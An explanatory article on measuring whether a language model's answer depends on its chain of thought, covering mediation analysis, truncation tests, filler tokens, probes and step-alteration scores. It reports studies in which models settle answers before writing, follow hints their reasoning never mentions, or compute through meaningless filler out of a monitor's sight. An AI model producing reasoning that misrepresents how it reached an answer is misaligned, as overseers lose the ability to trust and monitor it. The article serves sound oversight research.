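# Measuring how much a language model's final answer depends on its own earlier text

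## What does it mean for an answer to depend on the model's own earlier text?

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a large language model writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought or chain, before it gives its final answer. Researchers first obtained chains by adding worked examples or an instruction such as "let's think step by step" to the question. Developers now also train models to write a chain whatever the question. The chain usually raises accuracy on problems that take several steps, and it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether the answer depends on the chain, researchers cut the chain short, alter it or replace it, and see whether the answer changes.

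The main reason to measure this dependence is oversight. If an answer depends on the text before it, a person or an automated monitor reading that text can learn what drove the answer, and may catch a harmful plan in time. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish tasks for which a model needs to reason in writing from tasks for which it only tends to do so. They trust monitoring more when the written reasoning is necessary, though even then the model may not write down the incriminating part. Much published work already assumes that answers depend on the written reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 21.7% based a central claim on the chain being an account of the model's internal computation. Dependence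 alone would not justify that assumption, since an answer can depend on text that misdescribes how the model reached it.

### How a model writes and rereads its text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as

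Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's question, M is the model and ⊕ means adding a token to the end. The same rule produces the chain and the answer. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word each time.

On every run, the model recomputes the same internal states at each earlier token and can use them when processing later tokens. It can therefore still use a partial result that it computed at an earlier token but never wrote down.

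Nearly all current models are transformers. In a transformer each token starts out as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and the running total at a given token is its residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the final token into probabilities for the next one. Two kinds of component do the adding, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. Feedforward blocks work on one token at a time. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, always from earlier to later ones. For each token a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one,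 and forms the weighted sum of the values:

output at token i = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all tokens j up to and including i

Here vⱼ is the value at token j, and aᵢⱼ is the weight on that value for token i. The head multiplies the sum by another fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

Within a run, information moves from one token to another only through attention, so researchers can block it there. If they set the attention score between two tokens to minus infinity before the head computes its weights, the weight between them becomes zero and the later token receives nothing directly from the earlier one. Doing this for a whole span of text is called attention blocking.

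The keys and values of past tokens do not change as new tokens arrive, so in practice the software stores and reuses them. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes this store, the KV cache, which grows with every token. The cache saves time and adds no information, because the model could recompute its contents from the text. But the keys and values at a chain token reflect everything before that token, including the question, so replacing them with states from another run (activation patching) is a different intervention from replacing the words.

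The layered design also explains why some problems need a chain of thought. Information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, never from a high layer back to a low one. A result computed in a high layer can therefore reach the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain at some point. The length at which this happens differs between models, so one model may need a chain for a problem that another can solve without one.

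### Two routes from question to answer

An invented problem will serve as an example. Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 7. How many does she have left? The model writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 7 = 29." and answers 29. While it produces the answer it can attend to the chain and also to the question itself, so the question has two routes to the answer:

question → chain → answer

question → answer

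The model can use both routes at once, and the wording of the chain does not show how much each contributes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) proposes three properties to describe the possibilities. A chain is *necessary* if removing or altering it changes the answer. It is *sufficient* if it is enough to produce the answer when other support, chiefly the question, is weakened. It is *complete* if the question adds nothing relevant to the answer once the chain is given.

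Jia and colleagues define sufficiency and completeness in terms of information. P is the question, C is the chain and A is the answer. Sufficiency means that the entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the chain is known, is low. Completeness means that I(P; A | C), the extra information the question gives about the answer once the chain is known, is close to zero. Necessity has no such formula because it concerns what happens under an intervention, which can't be determined from a transcript.

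Sufficiency also has an interventional version. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines a chain S as fully sufficient for an answer y when P(A = y | do(S), q) = 1. The "do" means that the experimenter inserts the chain rather than letting the model write it, while leaving the question q unchanged. The two versions can disagree. Because the chain and the answer both follow from the same question, an outside reader may be able to predict the answer perfectly from the chain even when the model does not use the chain and works from the question.

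None of the three properties guarantees another:

- If the model can do Ana's sum unaided, its chain may be sufficient and complete without being necessary, since the answer stays at 29 when the chain is gone. This is overdetermination: the chain and the question each suffice, and removing either one changes nothing.
- A weaker model might write only "3 × 12 = 36", answer 29, and fail without that line. Its chain is necessary but neither sufficient nor complete, because the 7 has to come from the question.
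- A model that has to call a coin toss may write "there is no way to know" and then pick a side at random. The question adds nothing to this chain, so the chain is complete, and yet it settles nothing.
- A chain ending in 29 may lead to 29 in most runs with the question blocked, while the question still raises the probability when it is visible. Such a chain is sufficient for most purposes and incomplete.

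The last case is impossible if the chain removes all uncertainty about the answer, because I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C). The question then has nothing left to add, so perfect sufficiency implies completeness. Jia and colleagues call the two properties logically independent, which is right as long as "sufficient" means low uncertainty rather than zero. In their experiments, a chain can be incomplete even when the estimated entropy is zero, because they estimate it with a separate reference model rather than the model that wrote the chain.

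Necessity can also differ between a whole chain and its parts. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares how much a chain raises accuracy with how often individual steps matter. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the chain raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 by 94 percentage points, but its steps scored only 1% on necessity. Taken alone, the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model needed the chain.

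### Direct and indirect effect

Necessity and sufficiency are often matters of degree, which can be measured with mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Most later work uses the definitions that Pearl (2013) gave in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001. In mediation analysis, a cause acts on an outcome partly through something in between, called the mediator. Here the cause is the question, the outcome is the answer and the mediator is the chain.

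Suppose that in a second version of the problem Ana gives away 8 pens, so that the chain ends in 28. Call the first question and its chain q₀ and c₀, and the second pair q₁ and c₁. Let p(q, c) be the probability that the model answers 28 when it has question q and chain c in front of it. A researcher can pair either question with either chain, which makes four combinations. The probabilities are invented:

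| | Chain ends in 29 (c₀) | Chain ends in 28 (c₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives away 7 (q₀) | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ana gives away 8 (q₁) | 0.10 | 0.97 |

The direct effect is how the answer changes when we swap the question but keep the old chain of thought. The indirect effect is how it changes when we swap the chain of thought but keep the old question. The total effect is how it changes when we swap both.

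- Direct effect = p(q₁, c₀) − p(q₀, c₀) = 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09
- Indirect effect = p(q₀, c₁) − p(q₀, c₀) = 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79
- Total effect = p(q₁, c₁) − p(q₀, c₀) = 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96

In this example most of the question's influence runs through the chain. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.88, however, which leaves 0.08 of the total unaccounted for. That remainder is interaction, an effect that appears only when the new question and the new chain come together:

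p(q₁, c₁) − p(q₀, c₁) − p(q₁, c₀) + p(q₀, c₀) = 0.97 − 0.80 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.08

Statisticians call this expression the mediated interaction, and it appears in the same form in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. Pearl showed that the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect in linear models, but in general they need not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) repeats an example in which a drug activates a protein in the body, and the drug and protein work against the disease only in combination. The direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the patient recovers.

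Because the question and the chain interact, the effect of changing one depends on which version of the other is in place. Swapping Ana's question moves the probability by 0.09 with the old chain and by 0.17, from 0.80 to 0.97, with the new chain. A single reported direct effect uses only one of these baselines, so two studies of the same model can report different numbers if their baselines differ.

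These quantities are hard to obtain in medicine because they require observing the same patient with and without treatment. Language models don't have this problem, because a researcher can run the same model on every pairing of question and chain. But a mixed pairing, such as a question about 7 pens followed by a chain that subtracts 8, contradicts itself, and the model may respond to the contradiction as well as to the chain.

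Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied the scheme to real questions. For example, they turned "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" into a question about Neptune and swapped the two questions' chains. They score accuracy and subtract in the opposite order, so their positive numbers are losses. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 lost 40 points when the chain changed and about 22 when the question changed. On GSM8K, a set of word problems, it lost about 21 points when the chain changed and 30 when the question changed, while ChatGPT lost 56 and 1. The balance between the two routes therefore depends on both the model and the task, and we can infer little about one set of questions from a score on another.

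The cause being studied can be one part of the question, such as a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) added a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, which could be right or wrong, and measured the probability of that option. They focused on chains of thought that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that never mentioned it. When they placed these chains under the original question, without the hint, the probability still shifted measurably in all nine combinations of three small models and three question sets. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through text that didn't mention it.

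### Keeping the rest of the chain or letting the model rewrite it

A researcher who changes a single step, rather than replacing the whole chain, must also decide whether to keep the later steps. Suppose the first line of Ana's chain becomes "3 × 12 = 38" and the second line is still "36 − 7 = 29". The model will probably answer 29, and the altered step seems to have no effect. If the researcher instead deletes everything after the altered line and lets the model continue, a procedure called regeneration, the model may write "38 − 7 = 31" and answer 31.

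Both results are correct, but they measure different effects. The later steps are mediators between the altered step and the answer, so keeping their text fixed measures the altered step's direct effect on the answer, and regenerating them measures its total effect. Pearl gives an example with the same structure, in which a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. A doctor can measure what the drug does by itself by holding every patient's aspirin intake constant, or what will happen when the drug goes on sale by letting patients take as much aspirin as they like.

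The fixed-text effect of a step in a chain will tend to be small whenever a later line repeats or incorporates the step's result. It can be zero even for a step that led to the rest of the chain. Regeneration captures that influence, but it also lets the model correct an error in the step, which makes the step look unimportant for a different reason. Barez and colleagues describe a chain that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then continues with the correct 13, without comment. Regenerated chains also vary from run to run even when nothing has been altered, so a single continuation is weak evidence. A low score for a step is hard to interpret unless the study states which procedure produced it.

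### Content and extra tokens

Deleting a chain of thought removes both its content and its tokens, and the model can do further computation at each token. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) separated the two by putting meaningless filler, such as rows of dots or counting numbers, between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet helped about equally, scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help. But Qwen 3 480B improved only slightly on one task and not at all on addition, and earlier tests on older commercial models had found no benefit from dots.

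A drop in accuracy after deleting the chain of thought does not by itself show that the model was using the chain's content, because deletion also removes tokens the model could use for extra computation. Replacing the chain with filler of similar length is a better comparison because it removes the content while keeping the number of tokens about the same.

The same experiments suggest that the picture of two routes is too simple. At one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, as much as 15.8% of the answer position's attention went to the question when there was no filler, but only 3–4% did when there was. Much of the attention moved to the filler, which in turn attended to the question. Brauer and colleagues then copied the stored keys and values at the filler dots from one problem into a second problem that asked for a different fact. The typical rank of the first problem's answer among the model's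 candidate tokens improved from 96th to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Swapping the text of the dots would have had no effect, because it was the same in both problems.

"Through the chain" can mean through its words or through the internal states at its tokens. Swapping the text tests the words along with any states the model newly computes from them. If a researcher blocks the answer's attention to the question, the original states can still affect the answer, and the model computed those states while attending to the question. To test the words alone, a researcher has to delete the question and rerun the model on the chain.

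## How much of the chain does a model need before it settles on its answer?

To measure how much of the chain a model needs, researchers cut the chain off partway and make the model answer immediately. Swapping the whole chain shows only whether the answer depends on it.

### The truncation test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the version of this test that later studies adapted. They used a 175-billion-parameter model from the AI company Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The procedure goes as follows:

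1. Let the model write a chain for a question, and split the chain into sentences.
2. Cut the chain after each sentence, beginning with an empty chain and ending with the full one.
3. Put each shortened chain in the place of the original and ask for the single most likely answer. This is the forced answer, and the model writes no more reasoning before it.
4. Record how often the forced answer matches the answer after the full chain.

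Ana's chain has two sentences, so the test uses three versions of it: an empty chain, "3 × 12 = 36", and the whole chain. The test only compares the model's answers with each other, so it doesn't matter whether 29 is correct. The prompt always includes the question, so the test can show that the missing part of a chain was necessary, but not that the chain would be sufficient without the question.

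Lanham and colleagues plotted the match rate against the share of the chain kept, and summarised each curve by the area above it, the area over the curve or AOC. With n + 1 evenly spaced cuts and match rates m₀ to mₙ, the usual approximation is

AOC ≈ 1 − (1/n)(m₀/2 + m₁ + … + mₙ₋₁ + mₙ/2)

Suppose a four-sentence chain gives match rates of 0.60, 0.60, 0.70, 0.95 and 1.00. Then

AOC ≈ 1 − ¼(0.30 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.95 + 0.50) = 1 − 0.7625 ≈ 0.24

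A score of zero means that the model gives its final answer from the start. In practice, scores stay well below 1 because guesses sometimes match the final answer by luck. On a question with five options, a model that guessed at random until it had read the last of the chain's four sentences would score 0.70.

The chains in the 2023 experiment were short, four sentences on average. These were the scores, with the model's accuracy with and without a chain:

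| Task | AOC | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
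| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three school science sets. A second test, in which the researchers inserted a mistake into the chain, produced almost the same ranking of tasks. How often the chain changed the answer had little to do with how much it raised accuracy. LogiQA ranked second even though the chain raised accuracy by only one point, which is possible if the chain corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong.

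To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute: the match rate at the empty cut, which is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain. They compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, the match rate rose as the models got bigger and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

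### The accuracy objection

A low AOC may instead mean only that the question was easy for the model. In the table, AOC falls as accuracy without a chain rises, with only TruthfulQA out of order. If a model can do Ana's sum without a chain, its match rate is already 1 at the empty cut and its AOC is zero, whether or not it uses its chain.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, pressed this objection after repeating the size experiment on three families of open models. They found a further problem at the other end of the scale. Weak models often favour one letter, such as A, whatever the question, so they give the same answer with and without a chain for a reason that has nothing to do with reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided one rate by another:

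normalised score = S / N

S is the share of questions that get the same answer with and without a chain. N is the share on which the model, answering without a chain, picks the same letter again after the options are shuffled. Normalising S by N removed most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the weakest models, but the resulting score closely followed accuracy. Across models and tasks, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised score, compared with 2.5% for the raw score.

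Some of that correlation comes from the formula itself. A model that always picks A has S = 1 and N = 1, so it scores 1. A model that gets every four-option question right, with or without a chain, also has S = 1, but its answer moves with the correct option to a new letter, so N is about ¼ and the score is about 4. The normalised score would therefore rise with accuracy even if the models used their chains in the same way. This weakens the 74% figure as evidence, but the argument about easy questions still counts against the original measure because it doesn't depend on the correlation.

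The size trend partly held up. Larger Llama 2 models changed their answers less often on both the raw and the normalised measure, but the turning point at 13 billion parameters was different in other families, at about 1 billion in one and below 7 billion in another. No direct reply to Bentham and colleagues appears to have been published, though the 2023 paper had already acknowledged that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

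An experiment with small models shows that a chain can be unnecessary and still influence the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five models four sets of two-option questions. Replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, which on its own would suggest that the models ignored their chains. But on questions about anachronisms, a chain rewritten to imply the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers.

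Accuracy confounds other measures too. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several automatic metrics with human labels of unfaithful reasoning. Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful chains at least as well as any of the metrics. In the paper's data, 69% of the unfaithful chains ended in wrong answers. A measure that gives its lowest scores to questions that are easy for the model would therefore tend to flag the wrong chains as unfaithful.

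Bentham and colleagues proposed a test that works on the model's parameters instead of its text. A researcher would trace each step of a chain to the parameters that hold its content, alter them, and check whether the answer gets worse than it does when random parameters are altered. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) comes close to this with a method that trains a model to forget the content of a step and then checks whether the answer changes. After forgetting certain steps, the model wrote a chain arguing for a different answer. This is good evidence that it had been using the content of those steps, but it doesn't show whether the model had been getting that content from the written chain.

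### Breaking the question into parts

The objection is weaker when the model and the questions stay the same and only the form of the reasoning changes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) compares an ordinary chain with two alternatives. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate conversation, without seeing the original question, and then receives the original question with all the subanswers.

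On a scale of 0 to 100, the area over the curve was 10.8 for ordinary chains, 11.7 for chain-of-thought decomposition and 20.5 for factored decomposition. Accuracy was 86.0%, 85.6% and 81.8%, respectively. The same model could presumably answer about as many of the questions without written reasoning in all three cases, so the higher score for factored decomposition probably reflects greater use of that reasoning. But the worked examples in the prompts also differed, and may have taught the model to rely on the subanswers.

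The methods ranked differently on a test in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary chains, 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition and 9.2 with factored decomposition. Chain-of-thought decomposition, which puts the subquestions in one text, made the model slightly more sensitive to truncation and also more easily swayed by the user. Factored decomposition, which puts them in separate conversations, helped on both tests, probably because those conversations don't include the user's suggestion.

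### Is it the content or the number of tokens?

Cutting a chain also removes tokens, so Lanham and colleagues tested whether the tokens alone were useful. They replaced the chain with strings of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest chain sampled for the question. Accuracy did not improve on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, so for that model the benefit of the chain came from its content.

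*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can be trained to use a string of dots in place of a written chain. The paper trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether any three digit strings in a list add to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With lists of twelve short strings, the model reached 66% accuracy when it answered immediately, which is close to chance, and 100% when it produced dots first. On a second puzzle, dots raised accuracy from 79% to 94%, close to the 95% reached with a written chain.

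The model learned to use the dots only from a particular mix of training examples. Half contained dots, and the other half contained written chains that listed the sum of every pair, each of which can be computed independently. When the model trained on dots alone, it was no more accurate than when it answered immediately. The same was true in nearly every run where later steps in the written chains depended on earlier ones. This fits how information moves through a transformer. Dots let the model compute more things in parallel, but it cannot write down a result at one dot and read it back at the next. Pfau and colleagues expected ordinary chains to be poor training for this skill because they are mostly sequential.

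Large models have since acquired the ability to benefit from filler tokens without any special training, as the experiments on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 showed. Brauer and colleagues also cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts. Kimi K2.5 produced its own filler in 71% of attempts when it was told not to reason in words. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 29% to 46%.

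Models do not seem to use filler the way they use a chain, though. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations with dots as filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

### Truncation in reasoning models

Developers now train models to write chains that run to thousands of tokens, and much of the interest in truncation comes from wanting to shorten them. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, cut the chains of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on a set of 500 competition-style math problems. Their full chains averaged about 2,400 tokens. Of the problems the model had originally solved, it still solved:

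- over 90% with the first 75% of the chain
- about three-quarters with the first 50%
- nearly half with the first 25%

A quarter of the solved problems needed something from the second half of the chain, so the later steps contribute substantially, though Han and colleagues took this result to mean that they contribute little. Cutting the chain short also turned some wrong answers into right ones, so the net loss of accuracy was smaller than these figures imply.

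Those percentages don't show how many of the problems the model could have solved with no chain at all. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, included that baseline for seven current reasoning models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut by number of tokens instead of by share of the chain:

| Tokens of reasoning allowed | Accuracy | Share of full accuracy |
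|---|---|---|
| 0 (question only) | 53.4% | 69% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 85% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 93% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 98% |
| No limit | 76.9% | 100% |

The model reached more than two-thirds of its final accuracy before it wrote any of the chain. The later rows also include chains that finished within the token limit and kept their normal answers. When the 1,500-token limit cut a chain short, forced answers were right only about 56% of the time.

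The loss in accuracy varied greatly between subjects. With the chain limited to 1,500 tokens, accuracy fell by 15 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by only about one point on each of two sets of medical questions. One of the medical sets was the hardest of the five, with 49% accuracy using the full chain. A longer chain helps mainly with questions that are hard because they take many steps, and less with those that need knowledge the model lacks.

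Forcing an answer after every sentence shows more precisely when a model settles on one. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this with several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The forced answer never changed on 87–99% of questions when the task was to pick a software tool, 50–68% of multiple-choice questions, and 8–31% of problems with numerical answers. The study's headline result, that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on only 32% of queries, is an average over these tasks, so it depends on how many queries come from each.

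Datta and colleagues also counted the tokens a model writes after its forced answer changes for the last time. On three harder benchmarks, these tokens made up 32–67% of the chain. The researchers describe this text as potentially redundant, but nobody can tell which change was the last until the chain is finished. When a model checks its work and finds no mistake, the check doesn't change the answer, but it would have if there had been a mistake.

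In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with what a person could tell from reading the chain so far, which they estimated by asking another language model whether the text had indicated an answer yet. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions, which mostly call for recall, forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the text indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, the forced answers and the other model's readings improved almost together. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same contrast between the question sets, but a weaker one. In the largest DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers could read the final answer from the internal states early in the chain. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, they could do little better than chance at first, and most of the improvement came in the second half. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions hardly differed,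 and Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend among the sizes they tried, so the link between size and early answers is clear only over a wide range.

All these results depend on how the researcher forces the answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes models that, when cut off very early, kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer. Researchers can prevent this by starting the answer for the model, for instance by opening a box that can hold only the result. An abrupt demand for an answer is also text the model would not have written itself, and may make its answer worse. Boppana and colleagues suspect this happened with their smaller models, whose forced answers improved less than their internal states did. A poor forced answer can therefore mean either that the model hadn't yet reached the answer or that the interruption hurt its performance.

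### Reading the answer before the chain begins

Researchers can avoid the interruption by looking for the answer in the model's internal states. They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes those states as input and predicts what the model will answer. Cox and colleagues built theirs from the residual stream at the last token before the chain. They averaged the states for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

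w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The closer a new state points in the direction of w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The probes scored above 0.9 on most tasks (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction, where the chain generally helped accuracy most. Both the probe and truncation results indicate that some answers are largely predictable before the model has written anything, and that answers are less predictable when the problem takes several steps.

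A probe can find information that the model computes but does not use, because it picks up any pattern that correlates with the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, planted hints that favoured one option and trained probes to identify that option. At the end of the chain, the probes did so with over 86% accuracy in two of three models, even when the model had not followed the hint.

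To test whether the model uses a direction, a researcher has to change it. Cox and colleagues added multiples of w to the residual stream while the model was writing, and this flipped more answers than adding random directions of the same size. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes a similar result for decisions about whether to call a software tool, which probes could detect before any visible reasoning. These experiments show that the directions can change the answer, but not that the answer was fixed in advance, because Cox and colleagues intervened at every token and so changed the chain too. In one case the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then answered accordingly, so the new answer may well have depended on that sentence.

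### Who can run the test

A truncation test requires the full text of the chain and a way to give part of it back to the model as its own unfinished reasoning, but it doesn't require the model's weights. Wang and colleagues ran theirs through a commercial hosting service, using answer-forcing formats that the service supported. Probes require more access because the researcher must read the model's internal states.

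Closed models have been hard for outsiders to test from the start. Bentham and colleagues could not repeat the 2023 experiment on Anthropic's own models, because the company offered the public only one model size and the procedure required inserting text while the model was answering. In 2026 outsiders still generally can't run the full test on the leading closed models, because developers have tended to show users only a summary of the chain. Cutting that summary short tests a text the model never read. Recent truncation studies have instead used models with visible chains, such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS.

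Outsiders can still run parts of this test. If a developer allows reasoning to be switched off, outsiders can compare the model's answers with and without it. This gives the match rate when none of the chain is kept, but not the rest of the curve. They can also put filler in the prompt, as Greenblatt did with Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

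## What happens to the answer when individual steps are altered?

A truncation test shows when the answer stops changing, but each cut removes all the later steps at once. Researchers therefore alter steps one at a time to find out which ones the answer depends on.

### Inserted mistakes and paraphrases

Lanham and colleagues altered individual steps in the same 2023 paper as their truncation test. They replaced one sentence of a chain with a mistaken version written by a second model, and deleted everything after it. The original model then continued the chain from there and gave its answer. The second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time.

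In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The researchers scored the results as they had for truncation, by the area over the curve. The score ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA and was higher than the truncation score on all eight tasks. Chance may explain part of the difference. A model that rewrites the end of its chain sometimes reaches a new answer even if the altered sentence had no influence, and the score does not correct for this.

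Later studies changed each part of the design. Some create the error by adding a small amount to every number in a step, which keeps the errors similar in size but doesn't work for steps without numbers. With either method, the altered step is usually one the model would not have written. Some studies cut off the later steps instead of regenerating them, so the altered step can't affect the answer by changing the steps after it. Others record the probability of the answer, because counting changed answers misses a drop from 0.98 to 0.60 that leaves the answer the same.

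Regeneration is harder to interpret with reasoning models because they can recover from errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they often answer correctly even after researchers insert an error into their chain of thought. One variant of the test ends the reasoning immediately after the error, so a model that still answers correctly must have recovered from the error without writing a correction.

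Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing to test whether the wording of a chain carries information that a human reader would miss. They had the model reword the beginning of its chain without seeing the question, so that it had no reason to work towards the right answer. They then put the reworded text back after the question and let the model write the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, so the exact wording probably wasn't what made the chain useful. The researchers didn't reword whole chains because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, which the model would then repeat. But a model that writes the ending itself can put hidden information back into it, so the test is weaker evidence about the end of the chain than about the beginning.

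### Deleting one step at a time

The simplest edit is to delete a sentence and keep the rest. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* did this with 16 models, and also gave each model single sentences from its chain to see whether one was enough to produce the answer. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Answer changes when one sentence is deleted | One sentence alone gives the answer |
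|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1% | 91% |

The paper attributes the high necessity in the first two models to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But it infers that Grok-4 had no such training from how the model behaved in these same tests, so the argument is circular for that model.

The paper combines the two rates into one score:

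score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A chain therefore loses points if one of its sentences is enough to produce the answer. This is reasonable when the model could have answered without any of the text. But a chain that states its result in two places also gets a low score, even if the model reads the result from one of them. The sufficiency rates are also hard to interpret. Kimi-K2.5 solved only 2% of the problems without a chain, yet a single sentence was enough 91% of the time. Few sentences contain a whole solution, so the model may have done further reasoning after reading the sentence.

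Low necessity has the same ambiguity. The model may not have used the sentence, or another sentence may have supplied the same information. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) raises the general objection to such tests that other tokens can restore what an edit removes.

### The True-Thinking Score

Suppose Ana's chain gives the number of pens twice: "3 × 12 = 36. So there are 36 pens." If a researcher changes 36 to 38 in only one of these sentences, the model can still take the correct number from the other. Changing one sentence at a time can therefore make both look unimportant, even though the model needs one of them.

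In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed the True-Thinking Score (TTS) for cases like this. They have since extended the paper to models released in 2026. They test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered. Each time, they cut the chain after the step, add the words "The final result is" and measure the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives after its full chain.

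Call that answer y\*, the question q, the step s and the earlier steps C. A prime marks an altered version. The two terms are:

necessity term: N = P(y\* | q, C, s) − P(y\* | q, C, s′)

sufficiency term: S = P(y\* | q, C′, s) − P(y\* | q, C′, s′)

N is the loss from altering the step when the model can rely on everything before it. S is the loss from altering the step when the earlier steps contain errors. The score is the average size of the two:

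TTS = ½(|N| + |S|)

Because the measure uses absolute values, a step counts as used even if it pushes the model away from its eventual answer. To alter a step, the researchers add a random nonzero whole number between −3 and 3 to the numbers in it. If the step has no numbers, they delete it.

For the second sentence of Ana's chain, the probabilities of the answer 29 might be as follows. The numbers are invented:

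| | Second sentence intact | Second sentence altered |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence intact | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| First sentence altered | 0.70 | 0.10 |

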